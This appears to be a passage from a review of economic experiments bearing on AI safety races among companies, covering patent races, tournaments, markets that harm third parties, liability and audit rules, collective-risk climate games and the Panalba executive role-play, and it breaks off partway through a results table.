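The games differ in how a player gets ahead. Players in a patent race spend more money, those in a tournament can gamble with their own results, and traders in some market experiments earn more by letting a third party come to harm. A company that skips a safety test also gambles and may harm others but, unlike a patent racer, it gets ahead by saving effort. Patent races therefore provide the least direct evidence on safety choices, although they provide the most detailed evidence on the effects of being ahead or behind.

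### Effort in patent races

In *Racing with uncertainty* (2001, published in a journal in 2002), Daniel Zizzo tested a 1987 model by Harris and Vickers. In the model, two competitors work through several stages towards a patent. The leader invests more than the follower, and both invest more as the gap between them closes. Zizzo's players mostly did not behave this way. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and the contest did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players did invest more near the end, as the model predicts, but investment tended to rise with progress whether or not players were tied, so the tie may not have caused the increase.

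*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found a much clearer effect of position. Its 94 participants each ran ten races against changing rivals. The first player to reach 16 points won 20 units of experimental money, worth five Canadian dollars, and tied players shared the prize. In each round a player could buy no points, one point for 0.2 units or two points for 0.8 units. If both players bought points, each got an extra one, to represent knowledge leaking between firms. Players started level in some races, and in others one had a head start of two or four points. Half of all races began at or near zero, and the other half began with both players at least halfway to the finish.

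The theory makes a stark prediction. Players who are level should both buy two points in every round. A player who is two or more points behind should give up at once, and the leader should then buy one point a round until the finish. When the gap is a single point, both should randomise. The participants' average purchases per round were less extreme:

| Position before the round | Predicted purchase | Long races | Short races |
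|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1 if two or more ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0 if two or more behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Followers tried less hard than leaders, as predicted, but many kept spending on races they were unlikely to win. Players with a head start won about 95% of the time.

Followers seem to have learned from experience to stop. In the half of the sessions that opened with the long races, followers bought an average of 1.10 points per round. In the other half, where the long races came after five short ones, they bought only 0.59. These were different groups of people, so part of the gap could be chance. Still, it is a reason for caution about the AI race game, in which each participant met one rival in a single race and had no such chance to learn.

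Chance may also explain why followers fell back in Kassab and Xie's game but not in Zizzo's. In Zizzo's game the results of investment were uncertain, so a follower could catch up through luck. In Kassab and Xie's game every purchase produced a known number of points, so a leader could protect a two-point lead by continuing to buy. In this respect AI research looks more like Zizzo's game, where a follower has better reason to stay in the race.

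Level races were also the most wasteful. If both players start from zero and follow the theory, they earn 5.2 units each, or 10.4 in total, but they could earn a total of 16.8 by racing more slowly. The experiment did not test whether such intense racing would make a technology more dangerous, because players could go faster only by spending more, and no purchase put anyone at risk.

Neither of these experiments varied the strength of competition, but *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018) did so in two laboratory experiments. Players invested in innovations that each moved a firm's technology up one step. Competition was stronger when two firms at the same level could keep less profit. Stronger competition led firms at the same level to invest significantly more and lagging firms to invest less.

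An invented example shows why the two effects are opposite. Suppose a leader earns 10 and a laggard earns nothing. Two level firms earn 5 each under weak competition and 1 each under strong competition.

| | Gain from pulling ahead of a level rival | Gain from catching up with a leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak competition** | 5 | 5 |
| **Strong competition** | 9 | 1 |

Strong competition makes being level with a rival less attractive, so firms that are already level have more reason to pull ahead, and firms that are behind have less reason to catch up. Whether competition makes a firm race harder therefore depends on its position. If AI developers respond as these players did, a policy that softened competition among them might slow the companies at the front and encourage those behind.

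Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 patent-race experiment by Silipo in which players could choose their investments jointly or separately. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started unequal, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. This breakdown is discouraging for anyone hoping that AI companies will agree to slow down, because an agreement would matter most when a powerful system is close. However, the players risked only money, and a shared fear of catastrophe might hold an agreement together for longer.

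Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races with several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, small changes in the rules decide whether rivals keep competing or one of them takes a permanent lead. Players reacted to such changes far less than the theory predicts, and play in most treatments moved gradually towards a permanent leader. Their behaviour fitted a model in which people make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. Players in the AI race game were similarly unresponsive when the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%. Experimenters are therefore unlikely to see people switch abruptly at a theoretical threshold.

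### Gambling when behind

A tournament pays people for beating others, so a player can gain from a gamble that does not improve their average result. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) had two players choose at the same time between a safe strategy and a risky one. In their theory, the choice depends on how large a lead one player has and on whether the two players' gambles tend to succeed or fail together.

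Suppose one player is 10 points ahead. Each can keep their score or take a gamble that changes it by a random amount. The amount follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. These invented numbers give the trailing player the following chances of winning:

| | Leader keeps score | Leader gambles |
|---|---|---|
| **Trailing player keeps score** | 0% | 16% |
| **Trailing player gambles, separate luck** | 16% | 24% |
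| **Trailing player gambles, shared luck** | 16% | 0% |

If the players' luck is independent, the familiar pattern holds. The trailing player does better by gambling whatever the leader does, and the leader's best reply is to play safe, which holds the trailing player to 16%.

If the players' luck is shared, both gambles have the same result, so a leader who copies the trailing player cannot lose the lead. The leader therefore wants to match the trailing player's choice, while the trailing player wants to choose differently from the leader. In equilibrium each gambles half of the time, so being ahead no longer makes a player more cautious.

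Nieken and Sliwka report that participants mostly behaved as the theory predicted. Nobody in the experiment was developing anything, but the role of shared luck may have a parallel in AI. If two companies train similar models and skip the same test, the same flaw may affect both. The leading company could then take the same risks as its rival without endangering its lead, though it would increase the danger to everyone else.

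In *Risk-taking in tournaments*, Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016) found that participants took more risk when a smaller proportion of them could win. They also examined whether people use simplified decision rules in tournaments, where the best choice requires anticipating what everyone else will do. On this evidence, a market with a single dominant prize would encourage more risk-taking than one with room for several successful firms.

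Data from professional weightlifting provide a check on the laboratory findings. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) analyses 41,550 attempts and announcements by 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each lifter has six attempts, three at each of two types of lift, and publicly announces a weight before each one. Only the heaviest successful lift of each type counts. Announcing a heavier weight is a bigger gamble, because the lifter gains more from success but is more likely to get nothing.

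Sports records are usually poor evidence on risk-taking because they show the result but not what the player was attempting. Weightlifters, however, announce the weight they will attempt before each lift. A lifter's best and worst interim ranks in a competition differ by 6.4 places on average, so Genakos and Pagliero could compare the same athlete at different ranks, and in some models within the same competition.

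Lifters took more risk when they were just behind the leaders. Moving from first place to sixth raised the announced weight by 1.8 kg, which is substantial given that lifters add only about 3 kg on average between attempts. The effect shrank further down the ranking, and beyond seventeenth place announcements no longer differed significantly from those of leaders. Most of the rewards go to the three medallists, so a lifter in sixth place has more to gain from taking a risk than one in twentieth.

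One rule of the sport makes the finding more convincing. After a successful lift an athlete must add at least a kilogram, while after a failure the athlete may try the same weight again. Lifters who have just succeeded tend to move up the ranking, so this rule alone would make those near the top announce heavier weights, but in the data they announce lighter ones.

Genakos and Pagliero also found that leaders failed more often at a given weight, so a leader can choose a cautious option and still carry it out badly. An athlete in sixth place was at least 10% more likely to complete the announced lift than the same athlete in first place. The researchers attribute this to pressure, partly because failures were also more common in closer and more prestigious competitions.

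### Do those behind take more risk?

The tournament and weightlifting studies suggest that trailing competitors take more risks, at least when catching up is realistic. Followers in Kassab and Xie's study spent less than leaders, and lagging firms in the experiment by Aghion and colleagues cut back when competition grew. These findings are compatible because effort and risk are different things. In a patent race, a follower pays for every attempt to catch up and gets nothing back after losing. A tournament player in second place who gambles and fails still finishes second.

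So the consequences of a failed attempt seem to matter more than being behind in itself. Weightlifters are somewhere in between, since an athlete who fails a lift can lose places as well as a medal. That may be why those far down the ranking stop taking extra risks.

Losers in the AI race game are exempt from setbacks, so tournament theory would predict more Unsafe play from players who are behind. Fernández Domingos and Han report some, but only after rounds in which both players chose Safe. They describe the older literature as showing that competition can encourage risk-taking, but that the effect depends on context. That context includes who bears the loss when a gamble fails. A company that could be bankrupted by its unsafe model faces a different choice from a player with nothing left to lose.

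A developer's distance from the frontier also matters. One slightly behind may resemble the weightlifter in sixth place, while one several years behind may stop racing for the lead and sell something cheaper. None of these experiments can show how far behind a real company would have to be before it made that switch.

### Markets with a victim

The players in these races and tournaments could harm only themselves and their opponents. A company that releases a dangerous product may injure people who never agreed to the risk, and economists have used laboratory markets to test whether trade makes people more willing to harm third parties.

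The best-known experiment, *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), gave participants a choice between money and the life of a laboratory mouse. The mice were young and healthy, but they lacked certain genetic traits and the laboratory had no further use for them. Before deciding, participants saw a picture of a mouse and a video of how it would die. In one condition, people decided alone between receiving €10 and saving the mouse. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 46% of these 124 participants were willing to accept the mouse's death for €10 or less.

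In the market conditions, a seller held the mouse and a buyer held €20. If they agreed on a price, they split the money and the mouse died. About 72% of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less when one seller bargained with one buyer, and about 76% were willing in a market with nine sellers and seven buyers. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. The news release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), compared the traders with shoppers who object to child labour but still look for the cheapest clothes.

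Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, call that conclusion unfounded and argue that the same results support the opposite interpretation. The conditions differ in several ways, whether or not that interpretation is right. Traders had ten rounds, while people deciding alone made one decision. Over ten rounds, participants can get used to the idea of killing a mouse, see others do it and have more occasions to give in. In a fairer comparison, people deciding alone would also make ten decisions.

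Responsibility also differs, because someone who decides alone is the only cause of the death, whereas a trade requires two people to agree. In the larger market, if a seller refuses to trade, the buyer may buy from someone else. These features could explain the higher numbers even if people value a mouse's life just as much. But they are also part of what a market is. The belief that a rival will go ahead anyway is what worries people about AI companies, so an experiment that removed it to make the comparison fairer would have left out something important. The mouse experiment gives some reason to think that people do more harm in a market of this kind, but it cannot separate the effect of bargaining from the effects of repetition, shared responsibility and watching others.

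Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao found a less gloomy result in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015). Firms in their market could make a cheap product that reduced the earnings of an uninvolved third party or a more expensive one that caused less harm, and consumers then chose which to buy. If everyone were selfish, consumers would buy the cheapest product and firms would never pay to protect the third party.

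In Switzerland, the responsible product sold at a premium and kept a share of the market throughout, even when sellers faced stronger competition or consumers had less information. The harmful product was significantly more common when the researchers ran the market in China, even though Chinese and Swiss participants showed similar concern for others in decisions outside the market. In both countries, consumers in the market showed less social concern than people making a comparable choice alone.

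That last finding is in the same direction as Falk and Szech's. The market seems to have weakened people's concern for third parties without eliminating it, and how much concern remained depended heavily on buyers. Sellers could afford to be careful because some customers would pay for it. The AI race game has no customers, so a Safe player always gives up money. If business customers will pay extra for a better-tested model, a careful developer has a source of income that the game omits. But customers can only reward precautions they can recognise, and many of the people an AI accident might hurt are not customers.

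### Forty-five designs for one question

A writer could easily pick whichever of these experiments suits an argument. To address this problem, Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to each design an experiment on the same question, whether competition affects moral behaviour. *Competition and Moral Behavior* (2023) reports the results. They randomly selected 45 of the 95 designs submitted and randomly assigned 18,123 online participants among them. The teams chose how to create competition and what to count as moral behaviour.

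Pooling all the data, Huber and colleagues found that competition made behaviour slightly less moral. The average effect was a little under a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another. A randomly chosen person from a competitive group would behave less morally than one from a group without competition about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect.

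The effect in the mouse experiment was much larger. The rise from 46% to 72% is about half a standard deviation by a common conversion, at least five times the pooled average. Markets may have an unusually strong effect on people's willingness to kill a mouse. Differences between the conditions may also have inflated the result, or the experiment may have become famous partly because its result was so striking.

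The more important result is how much the effect varied between designs. Chance alone would produce some variation, because each design had only about 400 participants. After allowing for this, Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effects also varied between designs, by about 1.6 times the average standard error (the typical size of the chance error in one design's estimate). This remaining variation is called design heterogeneity. With it, two competent teams can test the same hypothesis without mistakes, recruit from the same pool and still get different answers, because one measures lying and the other generosity, or because one has people compete for a bonus and the other for a rank.

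In a rough calculation with 400 participants in two equal groups, the standard error is about 0.10 of a standard deviation. The true effects would then vary across designs with a standard deviation of about 0.16, which is larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten.

Recruiting more people for the same design does little to help. The following figures show the typical error when a researcher uses the results to estimate the average effect across all reasonable designs:

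| Plan | Participants | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One design | 400 | 0.19 |
| One design | 4,000 | 0.16 |
| Ten designs with 40 people each | 400 | 0.11 |
| Ten designs with 400 people each | 4,000 | 0.06 |

Ten small experiments with different designs are more informative about competition in general than one experiment with ten times as many people in total. The large experiment would measure behavior under its own rules very precisely, but any broader conclusion would still depend on one team's design choices.

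Even the 45 designs probably understate how much results could vary. They all had to work online with volunteers playing for modest sums, so they resemble one another more than any of them resembles a company deciding whether to delay a product. The pooled effect, an average over tasks of that kind, is decent evidence that competition can slightly worsen behaviour when people have no special loyalty to the task, but its size can't be applied to safety testing.

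The AI race experiment also used a single design, so repeating it with thousands more participants would not show whether the results depend on its particular rules and labels. Researchers would learn more if several teams each designed their own race between a safe and an unsafe technology and ran it with and without competition.

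## Experiments on liability, audits and shared catastrophic risk

In the market experiments, traders who harmed a third party did not have to compensate it. Laws can make firms pay for the accidents they cause, or require audits that reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt. Economists have tested both kinds of rule. They have also studied shared catastrophes, which no court could remedy afterwards and which a group can avoid only if enough members pay for prevention.

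### How liability makes care pay

Under **strict liability**, a firm must compensate the people it harms, however careful it was. Under **negligence**, it must compensate them only if it took less care than the law requires.

Suppose a firm has a 5% chance of causing an accident that would cost other people 50. For a price of 1, it can buy a safety measure that lowers the chance to 1%. The measure prevents an expected harm of 0.04 × 50 = 2, so it is worth buying. A second measure that cost another 1 and removed the remaining 1% risk would prevent an expected harm of only 0.5. The efficient level of care is therefore the first measure alone, which is what an ideal negligence rule would require.

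If the firm cares only about its own money and faces no liability, it doesn't buy the safety measure. Under strict liability, the firm pays 1.50 on average with the measure (1 for the measure plus a 1% chance of owing 50) and 2.50 without it (a 5% chance of owing 50). Under negligence, a firm that buys the measure pays 1 and owes nothing after an accident, while a firm that doesn't pays 2.50 on average. Both rules therefore lead the firm to buy the measure, which is the efficient choice.

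But a firm can't pay out more than it has. The table gives the firm's expected cost for different limits on what it can pay:

| Most the firm can pay | Strict liability, with measure | Strict liability, without | Negligence, with measure | Negligence, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 22 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 15 | 1.15 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The firm buys the measure under strict liability if it can pay at least 25 in damages, and under negligence if it can pay at least 20, so a firm that could cover only half the harm would still take care. But its incentive stops growing once the harm exceeds its assets. If the accident would cost 5,000 instead of 50, the measure would be worth buying at any price up to 200, but a firm with assets of 50 would pay at most 2 for it under strict liability and 2.50 under negligence. Even a very rich AI company could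 have too little incentive to take care if its technology might cause a catastrophe.

### Care in the laboratory

*An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1990) compared strict liability with negligence and let participants choose from a wide range of care levels. In theory, both rules should produce the same level of care if the negligence standard is efficient. In the experiment, most participants under negligence met the standard and kept to it over 35 rounds, while those under strict liability took too much care at first and too little by the end.

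One plausible reason is that a negligence standard specifies how much care to take, whereas strict liability leaves people to work out the best level themselves. The experiment also had no real victim, since only the participant who caused an accident lost money.

Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, added a victim, a second participant who lost all their earnings if an accident happened. The participants were students in Jena, Germany, who first had to earn their place by adding up numbers. Each then received 40 units of experimental money, worth about €6.70, and decided in each of five rounds whether to spend 1 unit to cut the risk of an accident from 5% to 1%. The victim had either 30 or 50 units to lose. Everyone made these decisions before learning whether they were the firm or the victim. The instructions didn't use the words "firm"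 or "victim", and called an accident an "event". The students then played five more rounds with new partners.

| Rule | Predicted rate of care | Observed rate | Almost always took care | Almost never took care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 50% | 20% | 27% |
| Strict liability | 100% | 66% | 37% | 8% |
| Negligence | 100% | 70% | 43% | 10% |

Both liability rules increased care significantly, and the small difference between them could easily be due to chance. This differs from Kornhauser and Schotter's result, perhaps because participants here chose only whether to take care, so they did not have to search for the best level of care.

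More surprisingly, liability raised care by only 16 to 20 percentage points, when it should have raised it by 100. Half of the decisions were careful even when carelessness cost nothing, and about a third were careless even when care would have saved money on average. Participants who described themselves as more selfish took less care without liability, but their selfishness made no clear difference under liability. Angelova and colleagues conclude that liability works mainly by making selfish people behave as considerate people already do. However, participants rated themselves after the game, so some may have called themselves selfish because of what they had just done.

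If this result holds for companies, liability will improve safety most where managers care least about outsiders. Across a whole industry, it may improve safety less than the theory implies, because some firms would have taken care anyway. But these students were deciding about a stranger in the same room, and a manager under pressure from investors may find it easier to ignore people who are far away.

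In the experiment, participants under strict liability took care 68% of the time when they could fully compensate the victim and 64% when they couldn't, an insignificant difference. The theory predicted no difference, because participants always had at least 35 units left and taking care stops being worthwhile only below 25. The result therefore doesn't show that a firm's ability to pay for all the harm has no effect on how much care it takes.

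*Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules* tested pairs of firms that jointly caused a harm and might each be unable to pay their share of the liability. Each firm could invest to reduce the harm, but insolvency led them to invest too little. The better way to divide the liability depended on how solvent the two firms were relative to each other.

Liability may also influence people through norms, apart from any financial penalty. In *Laws and Norms*, participants could benefit themselves by taking actions that might impose losses on strangers. The experiment compared three legal rules (no law, strict liability and negligence), with enforcement either reliable or too weak to deter anyone. Liability rules strengthened concern for others, and strict liability seemed to do so more than negligence. *Law and Norms*, a later version of the study, reports that the effect appeared whether or not the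 penalty was large enough to deter. A law with penalties too small to deter a developer might therefore still change what its staff regard as acceptable, although the experiment studied only people making individual choices.

### Who pays the auditor

A firm can be held liable only if someone can establish what it did. An audit can supply that information early, but a firm that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, working with the state's pollution regulator and factories that had their own money at stake.

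Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying an average of about 24,000, probably because auditors often skipped some measurements and made up the results.

The study covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new audit system for 2009 and 2010. Under this system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges returned to the plants without warning and repeated 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings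 matched the engineers'.

To test how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers sent the same engineers to some of the plants still using it. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors also placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found only 19%. A reading in that band lets a plant pass without being suspiciously low.

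The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where they were independent, so the improvement probably didn't come only from better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

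The regulator's response to violations explains this pattern well. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from reporting honestly.

The estimate for emissions is less robust than the one for reports. It depends partly on extremely high readings at a few plants under the old system, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings are genuine, since the same plants had records of violations and high levels of other pollutants.

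The experiment also cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Random assignment, fixed pay and repeat measurements all started together. Auditors' reported readings jumped when the bonus for accuracy began later, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own.

An AI company that chooses and pays its own auditor would create the same conflict of interest. But the Gujarat reform also relied on a legal emissions limit, a second team that could measure the same chimney again, and a regulator willing to cut off a plant's electricity. To copy it, an AI regulator would need safety tests that a second team could repeat with similar results, and penalties large enough to deter developers. Without penalties, better audits might lead to more honest reports without making the models any safer.

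### Groups that must prevent a catastrophe together

A fine or an audit needs an authority to enforce it, and developers in different countries may not share one. Experiments on climate change have examined what people do when they must cooperate without such an authority.

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, players kept whatever they had not contributed, and the experimenters spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If the group fell short, its members had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing all their remaining money, depending on the treatment.

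A fair share is €20 each. Comparing it with giving nothing shows how the incentives change:

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Expected earnings if everyone gives €20 | Expected earnings if nobody gives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 90% | €20 | €4 |

At a 10% risk of loss, a selfish group should not try to reach the target. At 90%, reaching it is worth five times as much as doing nothing, and a player whose €20 would complete the fund does better by paying. But if nobody else is paying, one player can't raise €120 and does best to keep the money. Reaching the target and paying nothing are therefore both equilibria at 90%, and players have to trust one another to reach the better one.

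Most groups in the experiment failed. Even when the risk of catastrophe was 90%, only about half reached the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated this treatment. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that most groups missed by a small margin, which is the worst possible result. A group that collects €118 has contributed almost enough to avert the catastrophe but still faces the risk. Its members can expect to keep about €2 each, half of what they could expect if no one had contributed.

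These failures are discouraging because the game is in some ways easier than an AI race. The players knew the target and the danger, could see one another's contributions, and gained nothing from being ahead of anyone. The AI race game offers a large prize for winning, and in its private-risk treatments only the winner's own earnings are at risk. The race models combine a prize for one player with a catastrophe for all, but none of these experiments does.

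In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups, including those from mixed cultures, did better when players could share their feelings and expectations. Communication helped cooperative players keep contributing after the group had fallen behind, but it did not change the behaviour of confirmed free riders.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

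Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the effects of two kinds of uncertainty in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). When players knew the threshold for avoiding catastrophe, the vast majority of groups reached it. They did about as well when they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be. But when they were unsure where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed.

The threshold in Milinski and colleagues' game gives players a reason not to hold back. With a 90% chance of loss if the group falls short, and everyone giving €20, the fund reaches exactly the €120 it needs. A player who instead holds back the last €2 causes the group to fail and expects to end up with €2.20 instead of €20.

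If the threshold could instead be anywhere from €0 to €240, with every amount equally likely, holding back €2 raises the chance of falling short by less than one percentage point. The player keeps the whole €2, while the small added risk is shared by all six players. Players who care only about their own earnings will therefore keep cutting back until each gives about €2 over the entire game and expects to earn €5.40. If each gave about €18, each would expect to earn €11, so the game is again much like a prisoner's dilemma.

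In the theory behind *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2014), collective action succeeds when uncertainty about the threshold is below a critical level and fails when it is above. In the altered game, players can sustain complete safety only if the threshold is within about €8 of €120. If the range is any wider, each player gains by giving slightly less.

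Uncertainty seems to weaken promises too. In experiments of this kind, groups that knew the threshold contributed roughly what they had pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, players pledged less than they had proposed and then gave less than they had pledged. Groups did particularly badly when they didn't know how likely each possible threshold was, although contributing early and sharing the burden equally helped.

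AI developers disagree about whether there is a level of capability at which catastrophe becomes likely, and nobody can say with confidence where it would be. If the climate experiments are a guide, evidence about where the danger begins would increase cooperation more than further evidence about how bad a catastrophe would be.

### Rewards, punishments and promises in an AI race

Han, Pereira and colleagues have also studied rules that might make the teams in their AI race model safer. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* adds teams that always choose Safe and respond to what a rival did in the last round. One type punishes an Unsafe rival by slowing it down, for instance by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it. Another type rewards a Safe rival by speeding it up, perhaps by sharing staff or knowledge. Both types lose some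 of their own speed in doing so.

In the original model, when unsafe teams move one and a half times as fast as safe ones, safe development spreads only if the chance of a setback is above 78%. If a punishment is severe enough to halt both teams, the unsafe team no longer wins anything from a safe rival, so the outcome depends on how each type does against its own kind. Safe development then spreads whenever the chance of a setback is above 33%, a range that includes the entire dilemma zone. However, a race between a punisher and an unsafe team never produces the technology.

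Punishment does harm, by the model's own measure, when the risk is low. In this innovation zone, teams earn more by taking risks, and punishment that is effective and puts little burden on the punisher can stop them. Han and colleagues found that rewards avoid this problem and can, in several scenarios, speed up development while keeping it safe. They also found that adding a strategy that starts with Safe and then copies the rival doesn't make the population safer, although such strategies promote cooperation in many repeated dilemmas. This suggests that retaliation alone would be a poor substitute for regulation.

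A regulator who knew the risk could limit punishment of unsafe teams to the dilemma zone, but a regulator is unlikely to know the risk of a new technology. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose letting two teams agree, before racing, to choose Safe in every round. If either refuses, both may do as they like without punishment. If both agree and one then chooses Unsafe, its rival or an outside institution can penalize it.

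The payoffs explain why this might work. Here 1 is what each of two safe teams earns, ignoring the small cost of making an agreement. When the chance of a setback is 60%, two unsafe teams can expect 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 each, so both gain by agreeing to be safe. When the chance is 20%, they can expect 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 each, so both prefer to refuse. The penalty is necessary because, at 60%, a team that breaks its promise takes the whole prize from an honest rival and can expect 1.2, more than the 1 it would get by keeping its word.

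In the simulations, commitments improved safety in the dilemma zone more than punishment alone did, and they left developers largely free to take risks in the innovation zone. But if an accident would mainly hurt the public, two developers might both refuse to commit and benefit from it, so an entirely voluntary scheme would fail where outsiders most need protection.

Neither paper involves human players, and the published AI race game has no punishments, rewards or agreements. People also may not behave as the models predict. The simulated teams can see every unsafe move, whereas the regulator in Gujarat received false reports until the auditors' incentives changed. The students in Jena responded to penalties far less than a calculation of their earnings implied.

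The AI race game would provide a simple test of voluntary commitments. When the maximum risk is 60%, two players who always choose Safe earn more than twice as much as two who always choose Unsafe, but when it is 10%, they earn slightly less. An experimenter could offer each pair a binding agreement to play Safe at both levels of risk. If the model is right, players should accept it at 60% and turn it down at 10%.

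## Role-play studies in which people decide as executives

Researchers use role-play experiments to study decisions that executives make with the owners' money. An executive who pays for another month of testing spends that money and may believe the job requires putting the owners first, whereas players in the AI race game keep whatever they win. Participants in role-play experiments make decisions in an assigned role, such as company executive, and their pay often does not depend on what they choose.

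An executive role shows participants whose losses they should count. An executive also gets information from subordinates and needs colleagues to agree. The role may make participants feel less personally to blame for a harmful decision, since they can attribute it to the job. In the AI race game, each player represents a company but has no shareholders, colleagues or job description.

### The Panalba board

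J. Scott Armstrong, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, based the role-play in *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (1977) on a real dispute over a dangerous drug. (He is not the Armstrong of *Racing to the Precipice*.) Groups of seven acted as the board of Upjohn, an American drug company, at an emergency meeting in August 1969. They had 45 minutes to decide what to do about Panalba, an antibiotic that brought in 12% of the company's gross income in the United States.

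In the case notes, medical scientists estimated that Panalba caused 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year. Competitors sold drugs that worked as well, cost about the same and had no serious side effects. A panel of independent scientists had unanimously recommended a ban, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, was about to impose one. According to the notes, bad publicity was very unlikely to hurt the company's long-term profits, which removed one obvious selfish reason for withdrawing the drug.

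The board had five options. Armstrong invented an estimate of what each would cost, in millions of dollars:

| Option | Stockholders' loss | Customers' loss | Employees' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and destroy the drug | 20.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 22.0 |
| Stop production but sell existing stock | 13.0 | 13.6 | 1.8 | 28.4 |
| Stop promotion but supply doctors who ask | 12.0 | 16.8 | 1.2 | 30.0 |
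| Keep marketing until the ban | 11.0 | 19.6 | 1.0 | 31.6 |
| Keep marketing and fight the ban | 4.0 | 33.8 | 0.2 | 38.0 |

The customers' losses represent uncompensated deaths and illnesses. Fighting the ban instead of recalling the drug saves stockholders 16 million dollars and costs customers 33.8 million. Armstrong made the case this lopsided so that hardly anyone could defend fighting the ban on the merits.

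None of the 57 control groups recalled the drug. In 79% of them, the board decided to fight the ban with legal and political pressure, and the rest chose one of the three middle options. Armstrong also described the case to 71 faculty members, managers and students, and told them that Upjohn had fought the ban. 97% of them called the decision socially irresponsible, and nobody called it responsible. Only 2% said they would have made the same decision as chairman.

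Armstrong attributes the gap to the role, and compares it with Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people obeyed orders to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks. A closer parallel in his review is a field experiment in which a doctor telephoned nurses who didn't know him and ordered twice the dose printed on the box of an unauthorised medicine. Of the 22 nurses, 95% complied. When researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 94% said they would refuse. The nurses who took the call were doing their real jobs, so play-acting can't be the only cause of a gap between what people say they would do in a job and what they do.

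The Panalba figures are an imperfect measure of that gap, however, because the 71 respondents answered alone, while the boards had to reach a joint decision. The respondents were also asked about social responsibility, whereas the board exercise was presented as a crisis decision and never mentioned it.

The boards had read role sheets as well as the case notes. Three of the seven sheets described someone who already favoured Panalba, including the former president who had launched it and a doctor who had prescribed it for years. The current president's sheet contained a lawyer's plan to tie the regulator up in court and a lobbyist's plan to have the ban overruled. No sheet described a director who wanted the drug withdrawn. Armstrong correctly points out that nothing stopped participants from changing their minds during the meeting, but the discussion started with several arguments on one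 side. His paper reports no group that discussed the case without role sheets, so it does not show how much of the 79% came from those arguments.

### Telling the board whom to serve

In other versions Armstrong changed the board's duty. One told every director that the board had resolved in 1950 to maximise profits for stockholders. Another replaced this with a resolution to consider every group that contributed to the firm, including customers, employees and suppliers. In a third, which he calls the democratic board, representatives of consumers, employees, suppliers and the local community took four of the seven seats. The percentages are shares of groups:

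| Version | Groups | Fought the ban | Middle options | Recalled the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 57 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Duty to stockholders | 41 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
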